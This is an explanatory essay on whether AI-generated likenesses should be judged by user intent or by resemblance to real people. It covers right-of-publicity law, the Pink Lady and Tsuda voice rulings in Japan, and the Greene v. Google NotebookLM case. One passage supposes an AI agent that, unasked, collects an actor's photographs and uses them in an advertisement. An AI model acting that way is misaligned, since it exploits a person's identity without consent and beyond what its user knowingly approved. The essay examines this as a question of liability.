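# Judging AI outputs by user intent or by resemblance to real people

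## How an AI output can take a person's identity

Generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request, can produce outputs that carry a real person's identity, such as a 
recognizable face or voice, or an author's name on a book. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) uses the term digital replica for a video, image or audio recording "digitally created or manipulated to realistically but falsely depict an individual". Sometimes that individual has agreed. The singer Randy Travis, whose speech was limited by a stroke, used AI to release his first new song in over a decade. But "Heart on My Sleeve", a song released in April 2023, used AI copies of Drake's and The Weeknd's voices without their knowledge and drew more than fifteen million views on social media. Text can also use a person's identity. The Congressional Research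 Service's *Artificial Intelligence Prompts Renewed Consideration of a Federal Right of Publicity* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, mentions a writer who found apparently AI-generated books for sale under her name on Amazon.

When the person has not agreed, there are two ways to decide whether the output wrongfully takes their identity: by asking what somebody was trying to do, or by asking whom people recognise in the result. The two questions often have the same answer, and the difficult cases are those where the answers differ.

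### From a request to a face or a voice

Many image generators, such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) explains that a diffusion model adds noise to an image and learns to reverse the process. After training on many captioned images, it can start from pure noise and remove it step by step, guided by the user's written request (the prompt). The starting noise affects the result, so one prompt can produce many different faces. The basic model doesn't look up people when it generates an image, so a real person's face appears only if the model retained it from training or the user supplied it.

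Deepfake tools use images or recordings of a chosen person to put that person's face or voice onto someone else's performance. In *The Right of Publicity Can Save Actors from Deepfake Armageddon*, the legal scholars Preminger and Kugler (2024) describe how such a tool finds the features that many images of a face, or many clips of a voice, have in common. It then lays those features over a second body, which can be made to do or say anything.

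A real person can enter an output through a name, a description, an upload or the training data.

Prompting with a person's name is the most direct way to reproduce their likeness, but it works only if the model has learnt their face. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) paired the names of 1,269 people from Wikipedia, from the very famous to the obscure, with similar invented names, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. Four image models from the Stable Diffusion XL and Flux families drew every name four times, and face-recognition software compared the faces. The models could often reproduce a celebrity's face. For an unfamiliar name, they made up a plausible face from what the name suggested about the person's background, and the four faces tended to differ more from one another.

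Fame only moderately predicted how good the likeness would be, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.53 depending on the model. For the least famous tenth of the sample, the researchers' measures distinguished real names from invented ones about as well as chance. Those people all have Wikipedia entries, so someone without one is presumably even safer from this route, at least with models of that generation.

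A description can identify a person without naming them. A user who describes a public figure by job, hairstyle and best-known outfit is asking for a specific person, just like a user who types the name. A request for "a middle-aged detective" doesn't target anyone, but the output may still resemble a real person, depending on what the model learnt.

A user can upload a photo or recording to give a model the face or voice of someone it hasn't learned to imitate, including a private person. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2, it restricted image uploads that showed a photorealistic person, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*. Its March 2026 rules let users upload pictures of people after attesting that those people had consented, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* (2026) reported. This requirement relies on honesty,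 because users can falsely claim to have consent.

An image model can also reproduce a real person from its training data when nobody asked for one. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, tried 108 ordinary product phrases on an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 43 of them produced at least one memorised image template. Some outputs showed the faces of people who had modelled for shopping sites.

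### The right of publicity

In the United States, the law closest to the problem is the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control certain uses, mostly commercial, of their name, face, voice or other marks of identity. The International Trademark Association's short guide *Right of Publicity* includes nicknames, pseudonyms and signatures among those marks. A federal appeals court coined the phrase "right of publicity" in 1953, in a case about the publicity value of photographs. The right belongs to state law, and a study cited by the Congressional Research Service found it in 35 states as of 2020. States differ over who holds it. New York's statute covers everyone, not only celebrities, as Preminger and Kugler point out. Public Knowledge's *AI and Personality Rights* is therefore too sweeping when it describes such rights as designed for commercially valuable identities, which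 most people do not have.

California shows what a claimant has to prove. Under the state's judge-made law there are four elements:

- the defendant used the claimant's identity;
- the defendant took the claimant's name or likeness for some advantage, "commercially or otherwise";
- the claimant did not consent;
- the claimant suffered an injury as a result.

California also has a statute, which additionally requires a "knowing use" and a direct connection between the use and a commercial purpose. The same actor can therefore bring one claim in California that requires knowledge and another that does not. Congress may add a federal claim. Donaldson (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* that the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the NO FAKES Act in June 2026. The act would give every individual a federal right over digital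 replicas of their voice and likeness.

Three other bodies of law are closely related. Copyright protects creative works rather than people, so the photographer, not the sitter, usually owns the copyright in a portrait. Defamation law covers falsehoods that damage a reputation, so it generally doesn't apply to a flattering fake. Data protection law governs how organisations collect, store and use information about identifiable people, and it can apply to a training photograph even if no output resembles the person in it.

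### Three parties and two kinds of check

The developer is the company that trains the model, the deployer is the company that offers it as a product, and the user is the person who makes the request. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with the image generator in ChatGPT. The distinction matters because a developer can find out what went into the training data, a deployer can inspect requests and results, and usually only the user knows what the picture is for.

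Sometimes the company, rather than the user, supplies the likeness. The app Reface let people swap their faces with those of celebrities from a searchable catalogue that the company provided. Kyland Young, a reality-television cast member who appeared in the catalogue, sued the company. *The Right of Publicity in the AI Age* (2023), a memo by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes the case.

Companies can screen requests with an input classifier, a program that checks the request, including any uploaded picture, before the model generates anything. They can also use an output classifier to check the finished image, sound or text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a system that does both. A language model first screens the request and can refuse it. A separate monitor then checks the text and images going into the generator, and the finished picture before the user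 sees it. OpenAI trained this monitor to reason about "prompt intent" as well as the company's content policies.

The evidence a check can use depends on whether it runs before or after generation. Before generation, there is a request that may reveal the user's purpose, but no face to compare with a real person's. The finished picture alone may show a perfect likeness of a famous actor without showing whether anyone asked for that actor.

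### The two tests

The **intent test** judges an output by what the person or company behind it intended or knew. The **resemblance test** judges an output by whether it identifies a real person, regardless of intent.

Intent can mean target intent, which is the aim of depicting or imitating a particular real person, or harmful intent, which is the further aim of deceiving, humiliating or profiting from that person. Somebody who wants a picture of the prime minister on a bicycle for a birthday card has target intent but apparently no harmful intent. Some rules depend on knowledge instead of purpose. The U.S. Copyright Office recommended a federal law under which distributors would be liable only if they had actual knowledge that the item was an unauthorised digital replica of a particular individual.

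The resemblance test depends on whether a person is identifiable, meaning that the relevant audience would recognise them. Software can help by measuring how alike two faces or voices are, but the standard is recognition by that audience. Courts in right of publicity cases have sometimes come close to this test. Quinn Emanuel quotes a well-known judicial statement that what matters is whether the defendant appropriated someone's identity, not how. Strictly, that statement is only about the means of appropriation. It stops advertisers from escaping liability by finding a new way to evoke a celebrity, but leaves open whether evoking someone by accident should count.

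Neither test accounts for permission. Randy Travis's song would meet both, since its makers wanted his voice and reproduced it, but it wronged nobody because he had agreed to it. Free speech can also excuse an output that meets either test. Many state laws, for example, make exceptions for news and satire.

### Four cases

Four invented cases show how the tests differ. In each, the real person, if there is one, has not consented. The user publishes the picture without a name, because a caption could identify someone even if the face were not theirs.

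In case A, a user asks for an advertisement featuring a named actor and gets a good likeness. Something similar happened to Tom Hanks in 2023, when an AI replica of him promoted a dental plan without his permission. In case B, a user asks for "a middle-aged detective" and gets a recognisable actor, but didn't have that actor in mind and doesn't notice the likeness. In case C, a user names a real person and gets a face that doesn't look like that person's. In case D, a user makes the same request as in B and gets a face that resembles no one in particular.

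| Case | Request | Result | Intent test | Resemblance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A named actor, for an advertisement | A good likeness of that actor | Takes identity | Takes identity |
| B | "A middle-aged detective" | A recognisable actor | Does not | Takes identity |
| C | A named real person | A face unlike theirs | Takes identity | Does not |
| D | "A middle-aged detective" | No recognisable person | Does not | Does not |

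The tests give the same result for A and D but different results for B and C. The table also shows why neither kind of classifier is enough on its own. An input classifier can't distinguish B from D because they begin with the same request, and an output classifier can't distinguish A from B when they end in the same picture.

The actor in case B would find the intent test hard to accept, because the audience sees the same face as in case A and an advertiser could use it in the same way. But under the resemblance test, the user is responsible for a likeness they did not request and might not recognise, for example if the actor is famous in another country. The U.S. Copyright Office would reduce this problem by attaching liability to distributing a replica, not creating it, which would give the user a chance to look at the picture first. If a friend points out the likeness and the user publishes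 the picture anyway, they do so knowingly, which makes the case much closer to case A.

The results of Alper and colleagues suggest that Case C is the ordinary outcome when somebody types the name of a little-known person. Under the resemblance test, nobody's identity has been taken. Under the intent test, it is a failed attempt, and how much that matters surely depends on the user's aim. Someone who named a cartoon pirate after a friend has done nothing worth stopping. Someone trying to make a humiliating picture of a neighbour may try again by uploading a photograph, which a refusal of the first request might have prevented.

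*Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024), a bulletin from the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, describes a consent rule in Hollywood's contracts. Producers need a performer's consent for an AI-generated character only if it has a principal facial feature, such as the eyes or nose, that people would recognise as the performer's, and the producer used the performer's name and that feature in the prompt. Because the rule requires both intent and resemblance, it can apply to only case A of the four.

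The same bulletin treats any character "created to resemble an actual performer" as a digital replica, wording that refers to purpose. The union's 2025 contract for commercials uses recognisability instead. According to ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025), a synthetic performer is one that is not recognisable as any single identifiable human performer. The detective in case D fits that description, but the one in case B does not, even though nobody created it to resemble anyone.

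## Whose intent counts, and what kind

A rule about intent must specify how much intent it requires. Lawyers rank states of mind from most to least blameworthy, though the definitions vary somewhat between legal systems. Suppose a café chain uses an image generator to make a smiling face for a poster, and the face looks like a real actor who never agreed to appear. The poster is the same in every row of the table below, and only what happened at the chain's head office changes.

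| Standard | State of mind | What happened at head office |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | They wanted this result | The designer asked for that actor so that fans would stop and look |
| Knowledge | They were aware of the fact, whether or not they wanted it | The designer liked the smile, recognised the actor and printed the poster anyway |
| Recklessness | They were aware of a serious risk and took it without good reason | A colleague said the face looked like somebody famous, and the designer didn't check |
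| Negligence | They were unaware, but a careful person would have noticed | Nobody looked twice at a face that most customers recognised at once |
| Strict liability | Irrelevant | The designer searched the web for the face, asked ten colleagues, found no match and is liable all the same |

The intent test covers purpose and knowledge. The resemblance test is a form of strict liability because it ignores what the designer thought. Recklessness and negligence fall between the two, because a court would look at what the designer knew or should have noticed, and a designer would have less excuse for missing a very close likeness.

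A rule about state of mind must also specify what the person has to know or intend. Every designer in the table knows that there is a face on the poster, but only some of them know whose face it resembles. A law against "knowingly" using another person's likeness could require either that the designer knew they were using the picture or that they knew it showed a real person. Designers almost always know they are using the picture, so the first reading would exclude almost no one. The second reading is more plausible and, unlike the first, it protects the designer who searched and found nothing.

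### Target, money and harm

People make likenesses for different reasons. A student who generates a video of a famous physicist explaining a homework problem, and shows it to nobody, has target intent but no commercial or harmful intent. The café chain has commercial intent because it wants to sell coffee, but its intent isn't aimed at any particular person unless it asked for the actor. Someone who makes a degrading fake of a former partner and posts it for free has target and harmful intent, but no commercial intent.

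A maker must have a particular person in mind to intend them harm, but can intend to deceive without thinking of anyone in particular. For example, a fraudster who invents a bank manager's voice to trick pensioners may not be imitating any real person, and a law against fraud can punish this without considering whom the voice resembles.

Existing rules differ in which of these aims they require. The SAG-AFTRA bulletin's phrase about characters "created to resemble an actual performer" requires only target intent. California's right of publicity statute, section 3344 of the state's Civil Code, requires knowledge and a commercial purpose, but no wish to harm. It would not cover the former partner's free fake. The state's judge-made claim requires neither knowledge nor a commercial purpose, so the café designer's honest mistake would apparently be no defence.

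In Preminger and Kugler's account, a commercial use of a likeness exploits someone's identity purely to attract customers to an underlying product. The hope of making money isn't enough to make a use commercial, because film studios and newspapers hope for that too. They explain that American courts nearly always find liability for commercial uses, such as advertisements, while the First Amendment may protect expressive ones, such as films. A studio that puts a replica of an actor in a drama may therefore have a better free speech defence than a café that puts one on a poster, even if the studio earns far more from it. Preminger and Kugler think this protection is too broad for deepfakes, which can replace the actor altogether.

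### What counts as knowing

Kyland Young's lawsuit over the face-swapping app Reface depended partly on the word "knowingly" in California's statute. NeoCortext, which makes the app, argued that Young could not show it had knowingly used his identity. According to *Reface/Off* (2023), by the law firm Perkins Coie, Young replied that NeoCortext had programmed the app to collect video clips of him, index them in a database and let users put their faces over his, all for the company's profit.

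The dispute was over whether the statute requires affirmative knowledge, meaning that NeoCortext was actually aware of using Young's identity. The alternative was to include constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to someone who should have known, even if they didn't. The court found that NeoCortext had not given enough support for limiting the statute to affirmative knowledge, and in 2023 it allowed the case to continue.

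When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a claim at the outset, the judge reads the alleged facts in the claimant's favour and decides only whether the claim could succeed, so the court did not hold that NeoCortext had broken the law. The facts also helped Young, because NeoCortext had compiled the catalogue itself and could hardly claim not to know what was in it.

A developer that trains an image generator on pictures from across the web knows that the training data includes real people. Suppose its tests show that one generated face in ten thousand closely resembles someone in that data. The developer then knows that some customers will receive a real person's face, but usually not which customers or whose face. Road engineers know that people will die on a new motorway. We wouldn't say the engineers knowingly killed those people, but we would blame the engineers for leaving out a crash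 barrier. Similarly, it seems more natural to ask whether the developer was negligent, that is, whether it failed to take reasonable precautions, than whether it "knowingly" used each face.

A rule that requires actual knowledge also gives deployers an incentive not to check for likenesses. A deployer that compares every finished picture with a gallery of famous faces will learn about likenesses and could be liable if it releases them, so it is safer not to look. A constructive knowledge standard removes this incentive, but it also moves the rule away from intent and towards negligence. The U.S. Copyright Office's proposal to make distributors liable only if they have actual knowledge would leave more of the incentive in place.

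### Exploiting a person's appeal in Japan

Japanese courts decide right of publicity cases mainly by the purpose of the use. Japan has no statute on this right, and its Supreme Court set out the main rule in 2012, in a case about Pink Lady, a female singing duo who were very popular in the late 1970s. A weekly magazine had printed 14 photographs of them without their consent, alongside an article about losing weight by copying their dance moves.

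In the English translation published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the court ruled that unauthorised use of someone's portrait infringes the right if its "sole purpose" is to take advantage of the portrait's "customer appeal", meaning its power to attract buyers. The judgment describes three kinds of case that meet this test:

- the portrait is itself the product, as with a poster of a singer;
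- the portrait distinguishes a product from others, as on character merchandise;
- the portrait advertises a product.

The singers lost. The court noted that the article was about the diet rather than Pink Lady, and that the photographs were small, black and white, and appeared on only three pages of a magazine of about 200. It concluded that the magazine had used them to bring back readers' memories and supplement the text. The court mentioned no evidence of what any editor was thinking. A judge can determine "purpose" in this sense from the published pages, so an editor who privately hoped the photographs would sell copies would presumably still have won.

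The word "sole" seems to mean that any other purpose would excuse the use. In a separate opinion agreeing with the result, Justice Kanetsuki called this too strict. He wrote that a court may still treat exploiting the person's appeal as the sole purpose if the article is only a pretext for a large photograph. But he also wanted the right to stay narrow, because most news organisations operate commercially and a celebrity's picture may well attract readers to a legitimate story. He suggested that outside the three typical cases, courts should find an infringement only if the intention to exploit someone's appeal is as strong as in those cases.

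Generative AI exposes a gap in the 2012 test. The café poster uses a portrait to advertise a product, so it looks like one of the typical cases. But a designer who doesn't recognise the actor can't be trying to exploit the actor's fame. This mismatch was rare in 2012, because an advertiser who printed a celebrity's portrait nearly always knew whose it was.

The Pink Lady case was about photographs, and until 2026 it was uncertain whether the same protection covered voices. In August 2026 an expert panel under Japan's Justice Ministry concluded that it did. The ministry wants lawyers, businesses and rights holders to use the panel's report as guidelines, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Panel OKs Protection of Right of Voice* (2026). In July the Japanese performers' union 日俳連 had explained the draft to its members in *法務省検討会の「肖像・声の無断利用」報告書案 声優・実演家のためのやさしい解説ドキュメント* (2026). According to the union's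 guide, using a voice without permission isn't always unlawful, because purpose, context, commercial use and the seriousness of the harm all matter. The guide also describes protection for both the economic value of a performer's voice and the performer's dignity. Protecting dignity could help the victim of a degrading fake made without a commercial purpose.

### The Tsuda ruling

The first court ruling came on 30 September 2026. Kenjiro Tsuda, a voice actor known for his deep voice and for playing Kento Nanami in the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*, had sued TikTok to have an anonymous account's videos deleted. The account, called "Nanami", had posted more than 180 videos, mostly about urban legends and the paranormal, with AI narration that sounded like Tsuda. It earned 500,000 to 750,000 yen a month, according to the Korean news report *日 '주술회전' 성우, 틱톡 상대로 "목소리도 지적재산권" 첫 판결 받았다* (박, 2026).

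The Tokyo District Court accepted that the right of publicity can protect a voice. Associated Press' *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (2026) quotes the presiding judge, Aya Takahashi, calling a voice "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait". The 2012 judgment had given the same reason for people's rights over their names and portraits. In the agency's translation of the ruling, Takahashi considered it an infringement to use Tsuda's voice without permission and with an "obvious intention" to exploit its commercial appeal.

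This formula may be easier to satisfy than "sole purpose", because an intention can be obvious without being somebody's only one. The difference deserves little weight, though, since one phrase comes from a provisional translation and the other from a news report. Both require an aim to exploit a particular person's appeal, and so combine commercial intent with target intent, but neither requires an intention to harm. TikTok's side argued that the videos had not damaged Tsuda's reputation as a voice actor, which might matter in a defamation case but does not answer a claim that somebody exploited his voice. It also doesn't seem to matter that viewers paid nothing to watch, since News On Japan's *Tokyo Court Recognizes Voice Rights in Landmark AI Ruling* describes the forbidden purpose as attracting "customers or audiences".

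Amber V (2026), in *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda’s lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed*, reports that TikTok's side also called the narrator a "generic male voice" and pointed to a website where the uploader said the AI had learnt from a friend's voice. Even if the friend exists, the uploader might have chosen him because he sounded like Tsuda, and then the purpose would be the same as if the AI had learnt from Tsuda's own voice. The name of the account makes it hard to believe that the uploader wasn't thinking of Tsuda.

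Suppose instead that the uploader had never heard of Tsuda. Viewers often commented on the similarity, so an uploader who read the comments would soon have known about it. But someone who learns that a friend sounds like a star, and keeps using the friend's voice because it suits the videos, would break a rule against knowingly using a similar voice, but perhaps not a rule against exploiting the star's appeal. There is good reason to allow this, because a rule based on knowledge alone could stop the friend from licensing his own voice once somebody had pointed out the resemblance.

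Tsuda lost, even though the ruling was the first in Japan to recognise publicity rights in a voice. The court dismissed his demand to delete the videos because the account had already closed and the videos were gone. This was a district court judgment, so higher courts could still decide the question differently.

### When each party knows something different

In Tsuda's case the relevant intent was the uploader's, although the defendant was the platform. This makes sense because Tsuda wanted TikTok to remove the videos, and a platform can delete an infringing video without having done anything blameworthy. If he had sought damages from TikTok, what the company knew and when would have mattered much more. The same output can raise different questions about intent depending on whether the claimant wants the use stopped or wants damages.

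The companies that make and offer AI tools complicate the matter further. A narration app might offer a ready-made voice called "Deep Male 7", which the developer trained on recordings of one anime actor. The deployer bought access to the voice and knows only that customers like it. A user who has never watched anime picks it for a cookery video. Of the three, only the developer knows whose voice it is, and the developer has never seen the video.

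If a court judges each party only by what it knew about this particular video, the actor may have no claim against anyone. The court could instead pool the parties' knowledge, but then the user would be responsible for facts that only the developer could have known. It seems fairer to judge each party by its own conduct: the developer for building a voice from an actor's recordings without permission, the deployer for continuing to sell it after complaints, and the user for publishing a voice they had recognised. The developer in this example has target intent of its own, whatever the user was thinking. According to 박, the Japanese panel left room for this approach by saying that companies that develop or provide generative AI may share liability, depending on the degree of infringement.

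Sometimes no human chooses which real person an AI output resembles. Suppose a user asks an AI agent, a system that can carry out a series of steps by itself, to make an advertisement for hiking boots. The agent works out that an actor would appeal to hikers, finds photographs of the actor online and gives them to an image generator. The user sees only the finished picture and doesn't recognise the face. If a human designer had taken those steps, a court would easily find that the designer meant to exploit the actor's appeal. It is doubtful whether software can have intent in the legal sense. If it can't, nobody may be at fault under a rule that requires intent, and companies could reduce their legal risk by leaving such choices to software.

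Courts could avoid questions about the agent's mind by treating the agent like an employee and holding a company responsible for what it does. They would still have to decide which company, since the deployer built the agent and the boot company gave it the job. Courts could also use an objective standard, as negligence law already does, and compare the conduct with what a reasonably careful person or company would have done. They would then ask whether the deployer should have stopped its agent from collecting photographs of actors for advertisements, regardless of whether the agent "wanted" anything.

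It is unclear how much care is enough. A human illustrator might recognise a few hundred actors, while software can compare a face with many thousands. If courts expect companies to use the best software, the standard will rise as the technology improves, and small developers may struggle to meet it. A cautious company might also block any face that slightly resembles a celebrity, which would be hard on people who look like one.

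Sensible precautions can also fail to prevent a resemblance to a real person. According to News On Japan, some voice-cloning apps make a user read out set sentences before they will produce a clone, which makes it harder to copy someone who isn't taking part. But if Tsuda's imitator really had a friend with a similar voice, the friend could have read the sentences, and listeners would still have thought they were hearing Tsuda.

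The law can hold the system to an objective standard and still consider the user's purpose. The hiking boot company and a fraudster who clones an actor's voice may produce equally good likenesses, but most people would want the law to treat the fraudster more harshly. Purpose can determine how severe the penalty is even if carelessness is enough to make a company liable.

### Can anyone take an identity by accident?

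So far the question has been which kinds of intent a rule might require. The case for requiring any at all can be put as a short argument:

1. To appropriate a person's identity is to use it.
2. Nobody can use a person's identity without aiming at that person or knowing that the result depicts them.
3. Therefore an accidental likeness that nobody involved has noticed is not an appropriation.

The first premise fits the law reasonably well. California's judge-made claim requires that the defendant used the claimant's identity, and Japan's Supreme Court described a right to stop others from taking advantage of one's portrait. But using people isn't the only way to wrong them. Preminger and Kugler worry that a realistic deepfake can "hijack" someone's record of behaviour, and imagine a fake Taylor Swift selling assault rifles that the real one would never endorse. The damage to her reputation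 would be the same if the likeness were an accident. A defender of the premise can fairly reply that this is a different wrong, closer to defamation, which the law should deal with separately. But then the intent test can't be the only rule about likenesses.

The second premise is weaker. If I take your umbrella from a stand, thinking it is mine, I have used your umbrella. I meant to use an umbrella, and not knowing it was yours may excuse me, but it doesn't change what I did. By the same reasoning, the café chain used the actor's face when it meant to put a face on a poster, even though it didn't know whose face it was.

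The analogy is flawed, however, because there is only one umbrella and I took it from you. A face that a model produces by chance was never taken from anyone, just as a man who happens to sound like Tsuda hasn't taken Tsuda's voice. If the chain had photographed a human lookalike without noticing the resemblance, it would be odd to say it had used the actor.

So perhaps the source of the likeness matters, rather than what anyone knew. This would separate two kinds of accident: coincidence, where the model combines features into a face that happens to resemble someone, and unnoticed copying, where it reproduces a face from its training photographs, as happened with the shopping-site models in the study by Yarkoni and colleagues. The umbrella analogy fits unnoticed copying very well, and the second premise fails there. For coincidence, the argument's conclusion still looks right, but because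 nobody took anything from the person, rather than because nobody had them in mind.

Someone could accept all this and still support the intent test on practical grounds. An advertiser can avoid asking for a named actor, but it can't check a face against everyone alive. Holding it liable for every resemblance would make the cost of a poster depend partly on luck. Justice Kanetsuki's point about news reporting also applies here, since publishers who can't tell in advance what is forbidden may avoid lawful uses.

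The actor can answer that this only decides who suffers the bad luck. The café chain chose to generate a face instead of hiring a model, it profits from the poster, and it can buy insurance. The actor had no part in any of this. That is a serious argument for making the chain pay something, such as the fee it would have paid a model, even if it did nothing wrong. The argument is weaker against a student or a hobbyist, who earns nothing from the picture and is unlikely to have insurance.

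The intent test still gives the actor some protection, because the actor can write to the chain and point out the likeness. If the chain then leaves the poster up, it does so knowingly. A rule based on knowledge can therefore stop the use from then on, but it offers no remedy for the period before the letter arrived. That may be a small loss for a poster that hangs for a year, but a video can reach most of its audience before the person in it has heard of it.

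## When an output identifies a real person

Under the resemblance test, the actor on the café poster would have a claim from the day the poster went up, whatever the designer knew. But the actor would have to show that the poster identifies them, and people may disagree about that. The actor's sister might recognise the face at once, while most customers see a stranger and one is sure it's someone else.

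An output identifies someone only if the relevant audience recognises that person, but the audience doesn't have to believe the output is genuine. Newspaper readers, for example, can recognise the prime minister in a cartoon while knowing that it exaggerates the prime minister's features. A label saying "made with AI" can therefore prevent deception without making the person less identifiable.

### Similarity, evocation and style

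A generated face can closely resemble a real person's without identifying that person to the people who see it. Suppose a generated face in a Belgian supermarket's leaflet is almost identical to that of a shepherd in Kyrgyzstan. Software comparing the two faces would report a close match, but the leaflet doesn't identify the shepherd to anyone who reads it. Conversely, a caricature may have little in common with a politician's face, measured point by point, and still identify the politician to millions.

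An output can also evoke somebody without depicting them. For example, an advertisement might show a cartoon penguin who sits behind a chat-show desk, wears a famous host's red glasses and opens with the host's usual greeting. Viewers will think of the host, and the advertiser benefits from the host's fame much as it would from a photograph. If evocation didn't count, advertisers could avoid paying people by evoking them instead of depicting them. The judicial view that the means of appropriation don't matter favours the host.

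But a rule against evoking people has no obvious limit. Desks and greetings are part of every chat show, so a new presenter who happened to wear red glasses would also evoke the original host, who could end up controlling much of the genre. It helps to ask viewers "Who is that?" rather than "Who does that remind you of?" But for the penguin, the natural question is "Who is that supposed to be?", and answering it means guessing what the advertiser intended. The resemblance test therefore partly depends on intent when an output is stylised, whereas people can recognise a photorealistic face without thinking about who made it or why.

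Many people can share a style, and they often learn it from one another. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He spent decades perfecting his voice* (2026) reports that David Greene, a former host at the American public radio network NPR, learnt from a colleague there to imagine he was talking to a friend in the room. A generated voice with the same easy manner may sound like public radio without sounding like Greene. The boundary between style and identity isn't sharp, because we recognise people partly by their manner, especially on the radio, where we can't see their faces.

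### Who has to recognise the person, and from what

Anyone who applies the resemblance test has to decide whose recognition counts. If only the general public's counts, the test protects hardly anyone except celebrities. Many voice actors are familiar only to fans or to the companies that hire them. Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, discusses a lawsuit in which voice actors alleged that their voices were their "recognizable calling cards". The court considered this allegation enough to make confusion possible at that early stage of the case, but it rejected their trademark theory because nothing suggested that the defendant had used the voices as trademarks.

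For a private person, the relevant audience may be tiny. If someone makes a degrading fake of a school pupil, her classmates would recognise her, so it hardly matters that the public wouldn't.

The right audience depends on what the rule is for. If the rule protects the money a famous face can earn, it makes sense to ask customers. In *Copyrighting People*, the legal scholar Rothman (2024) describes the broader aim of giving people control over whether they are in the public eye and "a say about when and how we appear". A pupil has that interest as much as an actor does. Rothman adds that people don't need incentives to develop a personality, so the usual economic justification for copyright doesn't apply to them.

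The test must also specify which features can identify someone. Faces and voices are the obvious ones, but a name in the right setting can be enough. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a comic story about a corrupt dentist, and the chatbot names him Lionel Achterberg and puts his practice in Norwich. If 300 people in the country have that name, one adult in 1,500 is a dentist, and names and jobs are unrelated, the expected number of dentists with that name is only 0.2. So if there is a real one in Norwich, his patients will assume that the story is about him. His claim would probably be for defamation, but he would still have to show that readers took the character to be him.

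Any one story is very unlikely to identify a real person by coincidence. But if the chance is one in a million, a chatbot that writes ten million stories will produce about ten that do.

The setting can identify a person even without a name or a face. In an advertisement, a helmet may hide a cyclist's face, but fans will recognize the champion by the zigzag pattern on the bicycle. An output classifier that only compares faces would miss the resemblance.

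It is also unclear how many people must recognise the person, and how sure they must be. Suppose an accountant's ten colleagues watch a video and all recognise him, while 2 per cent of another video's million viewers, or 20,000 people, recognise a soap actor. A rule that required most of the audience to recognise the person would protect the accountant but not the actor, and a rule that required a thousand people to do so would protect the actor but not the accountant. A low standard of certainty would cover faces that look "a bit like" somebody, while a very high one would let an advertiser copy a face and avoid the rule by changing the eye colour.

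### Greene v. Google

A lawsuit over Google's AI tool NotebookLM raises nearly all of these questions. The tool's Audio Overviews feature, launched in September 2024, turns documents into a podcast with a male and a female AI host. That autumn a former colleague emailed David Greene to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google. Greene had hosted NPR's *Morning Edition*, which had about 13 million listeners, and now presents the political podcast *Left, Right & Center*. He had never heard of NotebookLM. When he listened to the male host, he recognised his own cadence and intonation, including the "uhhs" and "likes" he had tried for years to reduce.

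Greene sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a California state court on 23 January 2026. *Complaint* (Greene, 2026) makes four claims: one under California's right of publicity statute, one under the state's judge-made right of publicity, one for unfair competition and one for unjust enrichment. Greene alleged that Google had used recordings of him to train the male host, which he calls "Charlie". He also alleged that, "regardless of the precise technical means used", Google had deliberately made Charlie so similar to him that ordinary listeners reasonably believed the voice was his. He asked for damages for each podcast that users had generated, and for an order requiring Google to delete data obtained from him and stop offering products that rely on it.

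Google called the allegations baseless. Its spokesperson, José Castañeda, said that the sound of the male voice was "based on a paid professional actor Google hired". If that is true, it largely answers the allegation about training but not the one about resemblance, because an actor can sound like Greene. The resemblance may be chance, or Google may have chosen the actor for it, much as Ford once used a singer who imitated Bette Midler. The actor may also have supplied only the sound of the voice, with the pauses and filler words coming from other speakers.

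The best evidence that Charlie identifies Greene is that people named him without being asked about him. Mike Pesca, a podcast host and former NPR colleague of Greene's, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he immediately thought "That's David Greene". A writer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, described a voice that "sounded eerily like" him. But journalists know public radio voices unusually well, and Pesca's hobby is identifying the actors in television commercials. Other users thought they heard the technology podcaster Leo Laporte or the comedy podcast *Armchair Expert*.

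Greene also cites a review by the travel industry site WIT as comparing the AI host to him, but the passage he quotes doesn't mention him. It compares the podcast's flow and cadence to "your typical NPR explainer", which is evidence of a shared style rather than of Greene's identity.

Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, thinks the case may depend on this distinction. He told the newspaper that Greene may win if a jury finds that the voice is fully his, but may lose if it is "fundamentally an archetypal anchorperson's tone and delivery". The two aren't easy to separate, because Greene spent years presenting one of the country's most popular radio programmes and may have helped shape the archetype.

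### What the forensic figure shows

Greene also consulted a voice-recognition company that he doesn't name. It reported a confidence of 53 to 60 per cent, on a scale from −100 to 100, that Google had trained its model on his voice. Greene says the company regards any score above 50 per cent as relatively strong evidence that two samples come from the same speaker.

An exhibit to the complaint lists results from four speaker-recognition models, ranging from 0.53 to 0.61, and these appear to be similarity scores. Such a model turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice. The score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A score of 0.6 is the software's measure of how alike two voices are, so the 53 to 60 per cent figure is not the chance that Google used his recordings.

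As a control, the company compared the AI hosts with other NPR presenters. The highest score was 0.35, for A. Martinez, and most were much lower. Greene and Martinez, who are different people, scored up to 0.34 against each other. Greene's scores against the AI are well above that, which supports his claim that Charlie sounds more like him than like a typical NPR host.

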